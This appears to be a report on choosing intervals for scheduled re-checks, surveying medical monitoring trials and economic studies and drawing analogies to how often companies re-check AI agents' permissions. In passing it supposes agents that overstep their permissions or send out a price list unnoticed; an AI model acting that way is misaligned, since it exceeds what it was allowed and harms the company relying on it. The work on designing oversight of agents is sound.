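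Averaging does not remove a bias. Morris and colleagues found that, in the first three months, blood pressure readings on the first day of a monitoring week averaged 3.5 mmHg higher than on the seventh, probably because being measured made patients tense. British guidelines leave out the first day for this reason. A three-day average was off by 3.7 mmHg in the first month compared with the average of the other six days, and a five-day average was off by 2.2. After six months of practice, these errors had fallen to 2.9 and 1.8.

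*A Bayesian Modeling Approach to Optimize Longitudinal Biomarker Sampling Schedules* (Keith, Corley and colleagues, 2026) used hormone data from 35 girls to compare nine schedules, with one, two or three samples every three, six or twelve months. Precision did not improve steadily with the total number of samples, and beyond a certain point extra samples made the estimates for individual girls less precise.

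Repeated tests over a short period can also show how noisy one patient's results are. Phu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Variability and Reliability in Visual Field Testing*, simulated eye tests for 100,000 patients. With one test a year, it took a median of 11 years to get a stable estimate of a patient's variability, because the disease was progressing at the same time. They found that intensive testing within four weeks was far more practical. Such testing is easier still with software, which can take the same test many times in an afternoon.

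Keenan and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to follow a raised reading with a series of repeat measurements before changing the treatment. The table below compares this with averaging, using Rose and colleagues' figures for a patient who started at 130 six months ago. The calculation assumes that noise is independent from one week of readings to the next. There is a 7 percent chance that the patient's true pressure has reached 135.

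| Check at six months | True alarms | False alarms | Share of true rises caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week of readings | 4.4% | 13.0% | 63% |
| Average of two weeks | 4.7% | 8.4% | 67% |
| Alarm only if two separate weeks are both raised | 2.9% | 3.3% | 41% |

Requiring a second raised week removes three-quarters of the false alarms but misses more of the true rises. It also takes less measurement than averaging, since only patients with a raised first week need a second one. Averaging catches 67 percent of the true rises, compared with 41 percent when a second raised week is required, but leaves about two and a half times as many false alarms. For agents, the choice would depend on whether a missed problem is worse than an interrupted job.

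As another remedy, Rose and colleagues recommend yearly checks for patients well below the threshold and more frequent ones, perhaps every six months, for those closer to it. For a patient who starts at 125 instead of 130, they estimate that only 1 in 500 readings at six months would be a true alarm. Even at 12 months, true and false alarms would be about equally common.

Patients near the threshold need less drift to cross it, but noise also pushes them over it more often. At six months, the patient who started at 130 has about three times as many false alarms as the one who started at 125. Checking patients near the threshold earlier is therefore most useful when several measurements are averaged or the test is repeated. Similarly, an agent whose error rate is close to the allowed limit could have both an earlier review and a larger test.

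Frequent readings are mainly a problem when a doctor judges each one alone. Using Rose and colleagues' figure of 5.1 mmHg for noise, two readings a year apart estimate a patient's trend with a standard error of 0.60 mmHg a month. Thirteen monthly readings over the same year reduce it to 0.38. A company could likewise collect an agent's scores every week but decide only twice a year, based on the whole series, whether to change the agent's permissions.

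### What these intervals leave out

The minimal informative interval is based on a signal-to-noise ratio of one, a convention that doesn't account for how much harm a missed rise would do or how expensive a check is. If a missed rise could be fatal and a repeat test costs almost nothing, it could make sense to check much earlier and accept many false alarms.

The evidence that fewer checks do no harm is also thin. A review by Daguisy and colleagues found only two original studies on how often to screen adults for high blood pressure, and neither compared strokes, deaths or other health outcomes. One was Takahashi's study. The other, by Garrison and colleagues in 2013, used medical records to compare yearly checks with checks at every visit. Yearly checks reduced the share of healthy people with a false alarm from about 30 percent to 18 percent, with no significant loss of sensitivity. But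 the study included only 68 people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, too few to rule out a modest loss. Randomized trials of less frequent checking provide more direct evidence.

Some changes are cyclical rather than linear. Rose and colleagues note that systolic pressure is about 5 to 10 mmHg higher in winter than in summer. A patient who measures in July and again in January could cross the threshold because of the season alone. A yearly check compares readings from the same season. An agent whose work changes at the end of each quarter could show a similar cycle.

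These studies selected stable patients, which is the most serious limit on applying them to standing authorizations. Rose and colleagues excluded readings taken after a change in medication. Dai and colleagues left out patients who returned to the hospital with heart failure within six months, and stopped following the others when they were readmitted, changed medication or died. Patients who suddenly got worse therefore dropped out of the data at that point. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the patients excluded for early readmission might have benefited most from the test.

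An interval calculated from stable patients therefore allows for slow drift but not for sudden events, as would one calculated from an agent's scores between model upgrades. Dai and colleagues tell doctors to look for other signs of worsening, including symptoms, instead of relying on the blood test, and the equivalent for an agent is a re-check triggered by an event.

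## Randomized trials of checking more or less often

A randomized trial can directly test how often to check. Researchers randomly assign subjects to more or less frequent checks, then compare the two groups' outcomes. Nobody seems to have published such a trial of AI agents' permissions, but doctors have run several with patients.

Studies of the blood thinner warfarin suggest that comparisons without randomization can mislead badly. Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so patients need regular blood tests. *Outcomes of Warfarin Home INR Monitoring vs Office-Based Monitoring* used insurance claims from 37,837 patients. Those tested at an office or laboratory had about twice the rate of clots, bleeds and strokes as those who tested themselves at home. Matchar, Jacobson and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Home Testing of International Normalized Ratio on Clinical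 Events*, randomly assigned 2,922 patients to weekly tests at home or monthly tests in a clinic. The rate of strokes, major bleeds and deaths was only 12 percent lower in the home group, a difference that chance could explain. The trial's unusually good clinics may account for part of the contrast between the two studies, but people who arrange to test themselves probably also differ from those who don't.

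### Fewer checks on stable patients

Dutch guidelines recommended that people with type 2 diabetes see their doctor or nurse every three months. In *Towards a more efficient diabetes control in primary care*, Wermeling, van den Donk and colleagues (2010) planned a trial to test whether visits every six months would be enough for patients who didn't use insulin and whose blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol were on target. Of the 2,215 participants, those with a strong preference got the interval they wanted, and the researchers randomized the rest.

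Xu, Mak and colleagues (2024) report in *Optimizing the frequency of physician encounters in follow-up care* that after 18 months, blood sugar was still on target in 93.3 percent of patients with six-monthly visits and 92.0 percent of those with three-monthly visits. For blood pressure the figures were 80.4 and 82.9 percent.

The Canadian trial *Warfarin Dose Assessment Every 4 Weeks Versus Every 12 Weeks* (Schulman and colleagues, 2011) enrolled 250 patients who had been on the same dose of warfarin for at least six months. All of them had a blood test every four weeks, but in the 12-week group the doctors saw only one real result in three. For the other two tests, they received invented results within the target range, so they had no reason to change the dose. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers made an exception for dangerously high or low results.

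Over a year, patients in the 4-week group spent 74.1 percent of the time in the target range, and those in the 12-week group spent 71.6 percent. Doctors changed the dose at least once for 56 percent of the 4-week group and 37 percent of the 12-week group. Many of the extra changes therefore did little or nothing to improve control. Because every patient still had a test and contact with the clinic every four weeks, the trial is better evidence about how often to act on results than about how often to collect them. A company could copy the arrangement by scoring an agent every month, reviewing its permissions every quarter, and stepping in early only when a score is extreme.

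The largest of these trials, COLOFOL, followed 2,509 patients after surgery for colorectal cancer. One group had scans and a blood test for a tumor marker at 6, 12, 18, 24 and 36 months. The other had them only at 12 and 36 months. In *More vs Less Frequent Follow-Up Testing and 10-Year Mortality*, Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and colleagues (2024) traced nearly all of these patients through national registries. After ten years, 27.1 percent of the frequently tested group had died, compared with 28.4 percent of the other group. Deaths from colorectal cancer were even closer, at 15.6 and 16.0 percent.

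### Scheduled tests and tests prompted by symptoms

Another choice is between a check on a fixed date and a check when something seems wrong. Park, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Routine Functional Testing or Standard Care in High-Risk Patients after PCI*, compared the two in 1,706 patients who had a stent, a small tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open, and a high risk of further trouble. Half were due for a stress test after 12 months, however well they felt, to look for signs that the heart gets too little blood when it works hard. The other half had standard care, in which doctors test when symptoms appear.

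Within two years, 5.5 percent of the routine-test group and 6.0 percent of the standard-care group had died, had a heart attack or gone to the hospital with unstable chest pain. Procedures were more common with routine testing. Doctors threaded a tube into the heart's arteries to examine them in 12.3 percent of the routine-test group and 9.3 percent of the standard-care group, and 8.1 percent and 5.8 percent had another operation to restore blood flow. Either increase could just about be due to chance. Among patients with disease in several arteries or in the left main artery, both kinds of procedure were more than twice as common with routine testing, and outcomes were again no better, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Surveillance Stress Testing After PCI* (2024).

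*Routine stress testing with subsequent coronary angiography versus standard of care* (Adamu, Mashilo and colleagues, 2025) combined this trial with five others, for a total of 6,290 patients. Some of the older trials used routine imaging of the arteries instead of a stress test. Repeat procedures on the treated stretch of artery were about 50 percent more common with routine checks (2.1 percent of patients compared with 1.4 percent). There were 18 deaths and 13 heart attacks with routine checks, compared with 20 of each without them. These numbers are too small to show whether routine checks prevent some heart attacks.

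Symptoms make a test more informative because patients who have them are more likely to be ill to begin with. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of blocked arteries and wrongly flags 10 percent of clear ones. If 3 percent of patients who feel well have a blockage, only about one in five of their positive results is correct. If 30 percent of patients with chest pain have one, more than three in four are correct. Adamu and colleagues make a similar point about real stress tests, which predict later deaths and heart trouble well in patients with symptoms.

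This supports event triggers for agents, but only for problems that produce a visible event, such as chest pain that sends a patient to the doctor. Nobody complained about the price list that the assistant sent in August, so a company would still need a scheduled check or an expiry date for cases like that.

### Differences the trials could have missed

None of these trials proved that two schedules are equally good. Researchers who want to show that fewer checks are good enough choose the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. They then calculate a confidence interval, a range of true differences between the schedules that fits the data reasonably well. Fewer checks pass the test only if the worst value in that range is within the margin.

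The table gives that worst value for each trial. The stent figure is an approximation based on the relative rates that Park and colleagues report.

| Trial | Outcome | More checks | Fewer checks | Fewer checks could be worse by up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Blood sugar on target | 92.0% | 93.3% | 2.4 points |
| Diabetes | Blood pressure on target | 82.9% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |
| Warfarin | Time in target range | 74.1% | 71.6% | 7.3 points |
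| Colorectal cancer | Death within 10 years | 27.1% | 28.4% | 4.8 points |
| Stents | Death, heart attack or unstable chest pain within 2 years | 5.5% | 6.0% | About 2.3 points |

In the diabetes trial, the six-monthly schedule counted as equivalent for blood sugar. Equivalence was uncertain for blood pressure, even though the observed gap was only 2.6 points, and for the share of patients who kept all three measures on target, even though the observed figures were almost identical at 69.8 and 69.5 percent.

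The warfarin trial had a margin of 7.5 points, so the 12-week schedule passed by 0.2 points. With a margin of 5 points, it would have failed on the same data. Whether a loss of 7 points is acceptable is a medical judgment, not a statistical one. A company testing a longer interval for its agents would have to make a similar judgment, preferably before seeing the results.

The cancer and stent trials were meant to show that more testing was better, but they did not find a benefit. This is weaker evidence for fewer tests than a trial showing that less testing is not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The colorectal result is compatible with anything from 23 fewer to 48 more deaths per 1,000 patients under the sparse schedule. Fewer patients died than the researchers had expected, which made the trial less able to detect a difference.

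Other colorectal trials don't settle whether intensive follow-up reduces deaths. Sørensen and colleagues cite a British trial of 1,202 patients in which 18.2 percent died with intensive follow-up and 15.9 percent with minimal follow-up. They also cite a 2019 analysis of many trials, most of which predate modern scans and treatments, that estimated 24 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with intensive follow-up, with a range from 60 fewer to 9 more.

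Matchar and colleagues' warfarin trial is easier to interpret because they stated the effect they planned it to detect, a 32 percent reduction in strokes, major bleeds and deaths with weekly home testing. The confidence interval ran from a 25 percent reduction to a 4 percent increase. That excludes a 32 percent reduction but not a smaller one that many patients would want.

### Continuous monitoring during labor

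Fetal heart monitoring provides the fullest evidence on constant watching. A midwife can listen to the baby's heart at intervals, or a machine can record it throughout labor along with the mother's contractions. Both methods are used to find babies who are short of oxygen and deliver them quickly. *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues, 2017) covers 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. Twelve of the trials compared continuous recording with listening at intervals.

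Continuous recording halved the rate of seizures in newborns, from about 3 per 1,000 to 1.5. It also raised the rate of cesarean sections by 63 percent and the use of forceps or suction by 15 percent. The review found no clear difference in deaths or cerebral palsy, though the confidence interval for deaths ran from a 41 percent reduction to a 23 percent increase.

Alfirevic and colleagues estimated the benefit and the harm for the same number of women, but warned that such calculations need caution. Doctors would have to monitor 667 women continuously to prevent one seizure. If 3.6 percent of women would otherwise have a cesarean, as in these trials, monitoring that many women would lead to 15 extra cesareans. If the usual rate is 15 percent, which is closer to modern practice, it would lead to 61. Whether preventing a seizure justifies the extra cesareans depends partly on whether the seizures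 do lasting damage, and the trials didn't follow enough children for long enough to tell.

The evidence on deaths may also understate the benefit. Most deaths around birth have causes that no monitor could prevent, and counting them can hide an effect on the rest. The protocol of a later trial, *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, cites an earlier analysis that counted only deaths from lack of oxygen during labor. In that analysis, continuous monitoring reduced the odds of such a death by 58 percent (confidence interval 2 to 83 percent).

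Alfirevic and colleagues calculate that a trial would need more than 50,000 women to show that monitoring prevents one death per 1,000 births. A company would need a similar number of grants to learn whether monthly re-checks of its agents prevent a disaster that happens to one grant in a thousand. Few companies have that many, so most could only compare more common outcomes, such as minor leaks or unused permissions.

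Most of the labor trials are old, and Alfirevic and colleagues rated only two as high quality. The trials also changed the kind of check along with its frequency, because a continuous trace contains patterns that a midwife can't hear. One trial of 4,044 high-risk women used the same machine in both groups, continuously in one and at intervals in the other. It found no clear difference in cesareans, but its data were compatible with an increase of nearly 100 percent.

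Little evidence supports even the interval for listening to the baby's heartbeat. Guidelines call for a midwife to listen at least every 15 minutes in the first stage of labor and every 5 minutes in the second. Alfirevic and colleagues trace these figures to the protocols of early trials, whose designers appear to have relied on common sense.

### How extra checks cause harm

The harm usually begins with a false alarm caused by noise, and most of it comes from what people do in response.

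In labor, a worrying heart-rate trace can lead to a blood sample from the baby's scalp or straight to surgery. Alfirevic and colleagues write that once doctors suspect a baby is in danger, they see an emergency cesarean as the only safe option. Yet the traces are poor evidence of lasting injury. For cerebral palsy, the reported share of false alarms is as high as 99.8 percent, even among traces with patterns that doctors consider serious. Different people also read the same trace differently, and the same person may read it differently the second time.

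The follow-up test after a stent is invasive and can reveal a narrowing that would never have troubled the patient. Doctors may find it hard to leave such a narrowing untreated, which would explain how routine testing can lead to more procedures without reducing deaths.

Constant monitoring can also divert attention. The recording machine occupies staff who could otherwise attend to the woman in labor, and it makes it harder for her to move around. Alfirevic and colleagues cite interviews in which British women described accepting the machine as the center of attention. In other studies, maternity staff valued the recording as protection against criticism and lawsuits, though they recognized it could give a false sense of security. A manager might keep a dashboard of agents' permissions for the same protection, whether or not anyone learns much from it.

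The evidence on worry is more mixed. ecancer's *Earlier chemotherapy treatment shows no survival benefit or better QoL* describes considerable anxiety among ovarian cancer patients about blood tests for relapse. But some people find frequent checks reassuring. In the Dutch diabetes trial, 93.5 percent of patients with three-monthly visits were satisfied with the schedule, compared with 88.5 percent of those with six-monthly visits. Wermeling, Janssen and colleagues (2013), in *Satisfaction of well-controlled type 2 diabetes patients*, also asked patients which schedule they would want in the future. Satisfaction is a poor guide to the right interval if frequent checks reassure people without making them safer.

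With agents, a false alarm might suspend the assistant in the middle of the office move. The manager would spend an hour reading logs, find nothing, and narrow the assistant's permissions anyway as a precaution. Someone would then have to send the remaining emails by hand. Meanwhile, another agent with a real problem would wait for its review.

### True alarms that do not help

An accurate check can also achieve nothing. After treatment for ovarian cancer, a protein in the blood called CA125 often rises months before a relapse causes symptoms. In *Early versus delayed treatment of relapsed ovarian cancer*, Rustin, van der Burg and colleagues (2010) tested whether acting on this rise helps. They measured CA125 every three months in 1,442 women in remission and hid the results from the women and their doctors. When a woman's level passed twice the normal limit, they randomly assigned her either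 to have her doctors told and begin chemotherapy at once, or to wait for treatment until she had symptoms or other signs of relapse.

The trial randomized 529 women. Median survival after the rise was 25.7 months with early treatment and 27.1 months with delayed treatment. According to *Management of relapsed ovarian cancer*, a review, the early group started chemotherapy 4.8 months sooner, and their quality of life also declined sooner, after 3.2 months rather than 5.8.

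The cancer had returned, but the chemotherapy available at the time worked no better when it started earlier. False alarms can't explain this result, because *CA125 and Ovarian Cancer* reports a false positive rate below 2 percent when a second test confirms the rise.

Rustin and colleagues counted survival from the rise in CA125, which came at the same stage for both groups. If they had counted from the start of chemotherapy, the early group would have appeared to live roughly three months longer, only because its count began sooner. A company could make this mistake with its agents. If it re-checks permissions more often, the time between finding a stale permission and suffering serious damage will probably grow, even if the damage happens on the same day as before. The company should therefore count the damage itself instead of measuring that time.

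For many stale permissions, acting sooner should help, because withdrawing a permission prevents further harm, though it can't undo harm already done.

### Trials in which closer monitoring helped

Heart failure is the clearest example of a benefit from more frequent checking. As the heart weakens, fluid builds up and pressure rises in the artery to the lungs, often before the patient feels worse. In the CHAMPION trial, 550 patients had a small pressure sensor in that artery. All had substantial symptoms and had been in the hospital with heart failure within the past year. Every patient sent in daily readings, but doctors saw the readings from only half of them. *Transcatheter Implantable Devices to Monitoring of Elevated Left Atrial Pressures* reports that patients whose doctors saw the readings had 37 percent fewer hospital stays for heart failure than the others over an average of 15 months.

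Because everyone had the sensor, the difference must have come from what doctors did with the readings. *Recent advances in the treatment of chronic heart failure* attributes it partly to changes in medication, including drugs that remove excess fluid. The trial did not show a clear reduction in deaths, according to *Heart Failure Remote Monitoring*. *Heart failure evidence update 2026* describes a later trial of 348 patients that found a similar 37 percent reduction in hospital stays and better quality of life.

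Home monitoring of warfarin has also helped some patients. *Is self-monitoring an effective option for people receiving long-term vitamin K antagonist therapy?* reviewed 26 trials with 8,763 participants. In trials where patients tested their own blood and adjusted their own dose, they had about half as many clots as patients with standard care (54 among 2,403, compared with 106 among 2,237). In trials where patients tested themselves but a clinic set the dose, they had almost the same number of clots as patients with standard care (95, compared with 96).

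The benefit of self-adjustment looks real, but its cause is uncertain, so these trials don't establish that frequent tests help only when someone can act on them immediately. Patients who adjusted their own dose spent no more time in the target range than those with standard care, whereas patients who only tested themselves spent 4.4 percentage points more. We would expect the opposite if faster adjustment explained the difference in clots. Matchar and colleagues' trial also supplied more than three-quarters of the patients who only tested themselves, and its comparison group had excellent clinics. Only 4 of the 26 trials had a low risk of bias.

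Xu and colleagues describe a 2012 Chinese trial by Hu and colleagues of 155 people with diabetes whose blood sugar was not under control. After a year, average HbA1c had fallen from 8.1 to 5.0 percent in patients seen monthly and from 8.7 to 6.3 percent in those seen every three months. The size of the effect is doubtful because the trial was small and an average of 5.0 percent is surprisingly low for people with diabetes. But the direction fits Xu and colleagues' wider review, in which more frequent visits helped patients who had not reached their targets and made little difference to those who had.

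The heart failure patients and Hu's diabetes patients were already doing poorly when the trials began, and their doctors could respond to a bad reading with a small, reversible change in treatment. The stent patients had no symptoms at the time of the routine test, and the response to a bad result was often another procedure. Fetal monitoring falls in between, since it prevented seizures but also led to major surgery.

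By this reasoning, frequent re-checks would suit an agent that has recently overstepped its permissions or just moved to a new job, provided the first response to an alarm is mild. For example, a company could require approval for the agent's outgoing emails for a day while someone investigates, instead of revoking its access. This reasoning comes from comparing trials of different diseases, so a company would do well to test it by randomizing its own agents to different re-check intervals.

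## Economic studies of the best interval

The trials showed how much worse outcomes might be with a longer interval, but not whether the savings would justify the harm. Xu and colleagues reported that in the Dutch diabetes trial, six-monthly visits cost €387 less per patient over 18 months than three-monthly visits. Health economists weigh such savings against any harm to patients by expressing both in money.

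### How economists compare intervals

These studies measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. A year in a state that people rate as half as good counts as 0.5.

To compare intervals, an economist simulates the same patients under each schedule. The simulation adds up the cost of the checks, the cost of treating illness that a check found late, and the QALYs that patients lost to that illness. With a price for a QALY, these combine into a single figure, the *net monetary benefit* of one schedule over another:

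net monetary benefit = (QALYs gained × price of a QALY) − extra cost

Suppose a longer interval saves £300 per patient but loses 0.01 QALYs. At £20,000 per QALY, the lost health is worth £200, so the longer interval is better by £100. At £40,000 per QALY, the lost health is worth £400, so the shorter interval is better. This is the same trade-off as in the inspection formula, but a simulation can give each patient a different risk.

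### Blood tests during long-term treatment

*Risk-stratified monitoring for thiopurine toxicity in immune-mediated inflammatory diseases* (Nakafero, Card and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to thiopurines, which suppress the immune system in conditions such as inflammatory bowel disease. These drugs can damage the bone marrow, liver or kidneys, mostly in the first few months. Guidelines recommend blood tests every two to four weeks at first, then every three months.

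The researchers first built a model to predict which patients would stop the drug around the time of an abnormal blood result or a related diagnosis. They used the records of 5,982 British patients to build it and tested it on another 3,573. Patients in both groups had received the drug from their family doctor for at least six months. In the first group, 405 patients stopped the drug in these circumstances, a rate of about 25 per 1,000 patients a year.

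The model gives each patient a score based on 14 characteristics, then converts it into a risk:

five-year risk = 1 − 0.938^exp(0.8 × score)

Here 0.938 is the chance that a patient with a score of zero goes five years without the event. The 0.8 shrinks the score because a model tends to fit its own data too closely. A 40-year-old man of normal weight with bowel disease, on a typical dose, who doesn't smoke or drink, scores 0.38 and has a risk of about 8 percent. If he had a mildly abnormal blood test in the first six months, his risk is about 18 percent. With the same test result and lupus instead of bowel disease, it is 30 percent. The predictions were useful but rough. In the second group, patients in the upper half of predicted risk had the event about twice as often as those in the lower half.

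Nakafero and colleagues then took one patient from each tenth of predicted risk and simulated five years of tests at intervals from three months to two years. They priced each visit, including blood tests, at £24.09 and a quality-adjusted life year at £20,000, and discounted future costs and health by 3.5 percent a year. Testing every two years had the highest net monetary benefit in every tenth.

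A rough calculation shows why. Over five years, testing every three months takes about 20 visits, while testing every two years takes 2. The 18 fewer visits save £434, which is equivalent to 0.022 years (about eight days) of full health at £20,000 per QALY. Two-yearly tests are therefore better value unless the average patient loses more than eight days of full health through late detection, with the cost of any extra treatment converted to days at the same rate. Discounting lowers this threshold to about seven days.

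Most patients never have a reaction, so the harm from late detection falls on the few who do. An average limit of eight days of full health lost per patient works out to about three months lost per reaction for the man with an 8 percent risk, and less than four weeks for the patient with a 30 percent risk.

Most of the saving comes from the first step away from three-monthly tests:

| Change of interval | Visits saved over five years | Saving |
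|---|---|---|
| 3 months to 6 months | 10 | £241 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 5 | £120 |
| 1 year to 2 years | 3 | £72 |

Moving from yearly tests to tests every two years can gain at most £72 per patient, even if it does no harm. In the tenth of patients at highest risk, the simulated gain was less than £60. Nakafero and colleagues' advice was more cautious than their results. They suggested testing low-risk patients every six months or every year.

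### What the result depends on

The least reliable inputs to the simulation are the risks that an abnormality will turn into an illness because a test came late. Clinicians on the research team estimated these risks from experience and tried to err on the high side. When the researchers tripled them, yearly tests became the best choice for the three highest-risk tenths, while tests every two years remained best for the other seven. Testing every three months was still worse than testing at any longer interval. The finding against three-monthly tests therefore holds even if the clinicians' estimates were much too low, but the finding in favor of two years is less certain.

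The study also left out the early months of treatment, which are the most dangerous and for which frequent tests are still advised. Hospitals usually manage the first four to six months, and the study followed patients only after a further six months of prescriptions from their family doctor. Nor did it include patients whom hospital specialists kept under their own care because of high risk.

Many patients already have fewer tests than the guidelines recommend. Fraser, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Persistently normal blood tests in patients taking methotrexate for RA or azathioprine*, followed 365 people with bowel disease who took azathioprine, a thiopurine, continuously for two years. Fewer than 40 percent had tests in every three-month period. Officially moving to tests every two years would therefore save a health service less than £434 per patient.

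On the other hand, the simulation left out the burden of attending tests. For *Patient and health professional views on risk-stratified monitoring of immune-suppressing treatment* (2024), Fuller, Hancox and colleagues interviewed 18 patients and 13 health professionals. Some patients nearly ran out of medicine while waiting for results. Professionals said they couldn't renew a prescription after a missed test, which could let the disease flare up. Similarly, an agent's work would stop if a grant lapsed because its owner was on vacation. Including such burdens would favor longer intervals.

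The price of a QALY also matters. NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service should pay for, now uses £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY when it appraises new medicines, though not yet for its other guidance. At £35,000, the saving of £434 is worth only four and a half days of full health.

*Cost-effectiveness of different monitoring strategies in a screening and treatment programme*, a study of hepatitis B in The Gambia, shows how a spending limit can determine the interval. More frequent checks always improved health, but the gains for the money kept shrinking. Checks every five years for people aged 15 to 45 cost $338 for each additional year of healthy life, within the assumed limit of $404. No official body sets how much to spend on preventing a leaked price list, so a company would have to choose its own limit before it could calculate an interval for its agents.

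### Intervals based on risk

If risk varies between patients, a single interval means some are checked too often and others too rarely. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes have regular eye photographs. *Safety and cost-effectiveness of individualised screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Broadbent, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial that assigned 4,534 people in Liverpool either to yearly screening or to individual intervals of 6, 12 or 24 months. For the group with individual intervals, a computer compared each person's predicted risk of a positive result with a limit of 2.5 percent at each visit and set the next interval accordingly. About 82 percent of that group started on 24 months.

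Over two years, people with individual intervals attended 43 percent fewer appointments than those screened yearly, which saved £17.34 per person. Screening found sight-threatening disease in 1.4 percent of them and 1.7 percent of the yearly group, a difference within the margin the researchers had set in advance. But most low-risk people were due only one follow-up visit in the two years, and 95 percent of participants were white.

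In October 2023, England adopted a simpler rule that moves anyone with two clear results in a row to screening every two years. Pitt, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025), in *A simple score-based strategy to improve equity*, simulated this rule using the records of 105,083 people in the more diverse population of northeast London. In the simulation, the rule cut appointments by 54 percent but delayed 1,444 of 3,694 diagnoses of sight-threatening disease (39 percent), or about one delayed diagnosis for every 160 appointments avoided.

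Pitt and colleagues then used a points score based on age, ethnicity and years with diabetes to keep the riskiest fifth on yearly screening. This reduced late diagnoses to 25 percent. It took about 90 extra appointments to prevent each late diagnosis, compared with 160 if everyone had stayed on yearly screening. Likewise, if a company knows that agents that handle payments go wrong more often, two clean re-checks might be a poor reason to re-check such an agent less frequently.

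Emamipour, van der Heijden and colleagues (2020), in *A personalised screening strategy for diabetic retinopathy*, calculated that individual screening intervals could save the Netherlands €11.4 million a year compared with yearly screening, but that 658 diagnoses would come late, some by as much as four years. They didn't convert the delays into QALYs, because that would have required a more elaborate and uncertain model. Their figures therefore don't show whether the savings justify the delays.

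### When people miss their checks

Economic models sometimes favor short intervals. In *Setting ambitious targets for surveillance and treatment rates*, Uyei, Taddei and colleagues (2019) simulated ultrasound scans for liver cancer in patients with livers scarred by hepatitis C. An early tumor has about a 40 percent chance of reaching a late stage within a year, and a scan costs $129. At actual rates of attendance and treatment, scanning every three months was the best choice, at $7,159 per QALY gained.

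But patients attended only 20 percent of their scans. If they miss scans at random, a three-monthly schedule produces one scan every 15 months on average. When Uyei and colleagues assumed perfect attendance and much wider treatment, the best interval was six months. Similarly, if a company orders monthly re-checks of its agents and managers complete one in five, the average interval is five months. The company could shorten that interval by ordering more re-checks or by getting managers to do the ones already due.

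### Frequent checks first, fewer later

The thiopurine guidelines start with frequent tests because the danger is greatest at the start. The rules for clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, take this pattern further. Clozapine occasionally destroys the white blood cells that fight infection. AIFA's *Clozapine* (2025), a letter to health professionals on the Italian medicines agency's website, sets out the new European schedule for patients whose blood counts stay normal:

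| Time on clozapine | Blood test |
|---|---|
| First 18 weeks | Every week |
| Rest of the first year | Every month |
| Second year | Every 12 weeks |
| After two years | Every year |

The letter cites a study of patients in Australia and New Zealand in which the risk of a serious fall in white cells peaked at 0.128 percent a week in the ninth week. By two years it had dropped to 0.001 percent a week, one 128th of the peak. If weekly tests are right at the peak, the inspection formula would set the interval at two years to about 11 weeks (√128). A rule that allows the same total risk between any two tests, as in the Liverpool trial, would set it to 128 weeks. The European interval of 52 weeks falls between the two.

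Certain events also change when tests are due. A patient with signs of infection needs a test immediately. Someone who has taken clozapine for less than two years and then stops for four weeks or more goes back to weekly tests. A company could similarly return an agent to frequent re-checks when it gets a new model, even if it has a long clean record.

Checking less often over time makes sense only if the risk falls. An aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, becomes more dangerous as it grows. *Discrete Event Simulation for Decision Modeling in Health Care* describes a British program that scans small aneurysms every year and larger ones every three months. Earlier modeling cited in the paper suggested that longer intervals would be cost-effective for the smallest aneurysms. An agent that keeps gaining tools and data is more like the aneurysm than the clozapine patient, so its re-checks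 should become more frequent.

### Where official intervals come from

Few official intervals are based on calculations like these. In *Flying blind*, Koschemann, Warkentin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 German, English and European guidelines for ten chronic diseases, including diabetes, asthma and heart failure. They found 163 recommendations on monitoring but could find no primary evidence for 87 of them. About a third gave little or no detail on how often to monitor, and 85 percent gave little detail on what to do with the results. Only 11 were purely recommendations against doing something.

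Elwenspoek, O'Donnell and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Evidence-Based Optimal Testing Strategies To Monitor Long-Term Conditions In Primary Care*, likewise report that no robust evidence supports current recommendations on monitoring. They start with whether a test is worth doing at all, a more basic question than how often to do it. They consider a test worthwhile only if patients are at risk of the problem it detects, a doctor can do something about it, and acting earlier helps. A fuller study of type 2 diabetes, *Evidence-based tests to monitor adults with type 2 diabetes mellitus* (2025), found strong evidence for only 2 of 15 tests and did not address how often to do those two.

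Guidelines can disagree widely where evidence is missing. For sulfasalazine, another drug for inflammatory disease, some recommend tests every three months indefinitely and others recommend stopping the tests after a year, according to *Risk-stratified monitoring for sulfasalazine toxicity* (Abhishek, Grainge and colleagues, 2024).

Administrative calendars can also set the interval. In *How much evidence is needed before additional testing is incentivised at scale?* (2026), Elwenspoek, Stone and colleagues criticize a British scheme that now pays family doctors to test the cholesterol of people with type 2 diabetes every year. Current guidelines recommend the test at diagnosis and after treatment starts, but not routinely after that. They argue that the interval should depend on patients' needs and the biology of the disease, not on the scheme's annual payment cycle. Britain's national screening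 programs already have to justify their intervals by how the disease develops, how well the test works, and whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

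## What happened when people, passwords and certificates were re-checked on a schedule

Governments and technology companies also run scheduled checks. These determine whether someone keeps a permission, so they are more like re-checking an AI agent's authorization than blood tests are. Some of the schedules have changed over time, and others vary between people by chance, so researchers can sometimes see which permissions a check removed and whether they should have been removed.

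### Food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. In San Francisco, most households must recertify every twelve months. They must send in a form and proof of income and complete an interview with a caseworker, all by the last day of the month. The interview is meant to help with the paperwork, not to decide whether the household qualifies, but a household that misses it loses its benefits regardless of its income.

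Homonoff and Somerville (2020), in *Program Recertification Costs*, followed 39,360 recertifications in the city between late 2014 and late 2016. Fewer than half succeeded.

| Outcome | Share of households |
|---|---|
| Recertified | 48% |
| Lost benefits, back within 90 days | About 24% |
| Lost benefits, back later in the year | About 6% |
| Lost benefits, still off after a year | About 22% |

Most of the households that returned within 90 days did so in the first month, after the office found them eligible. It is hard to believe that a quarter of all households became ineligible just as their paperwork was due and eligible again a few weeks later, though a few may have briefly earned too much to qualify.

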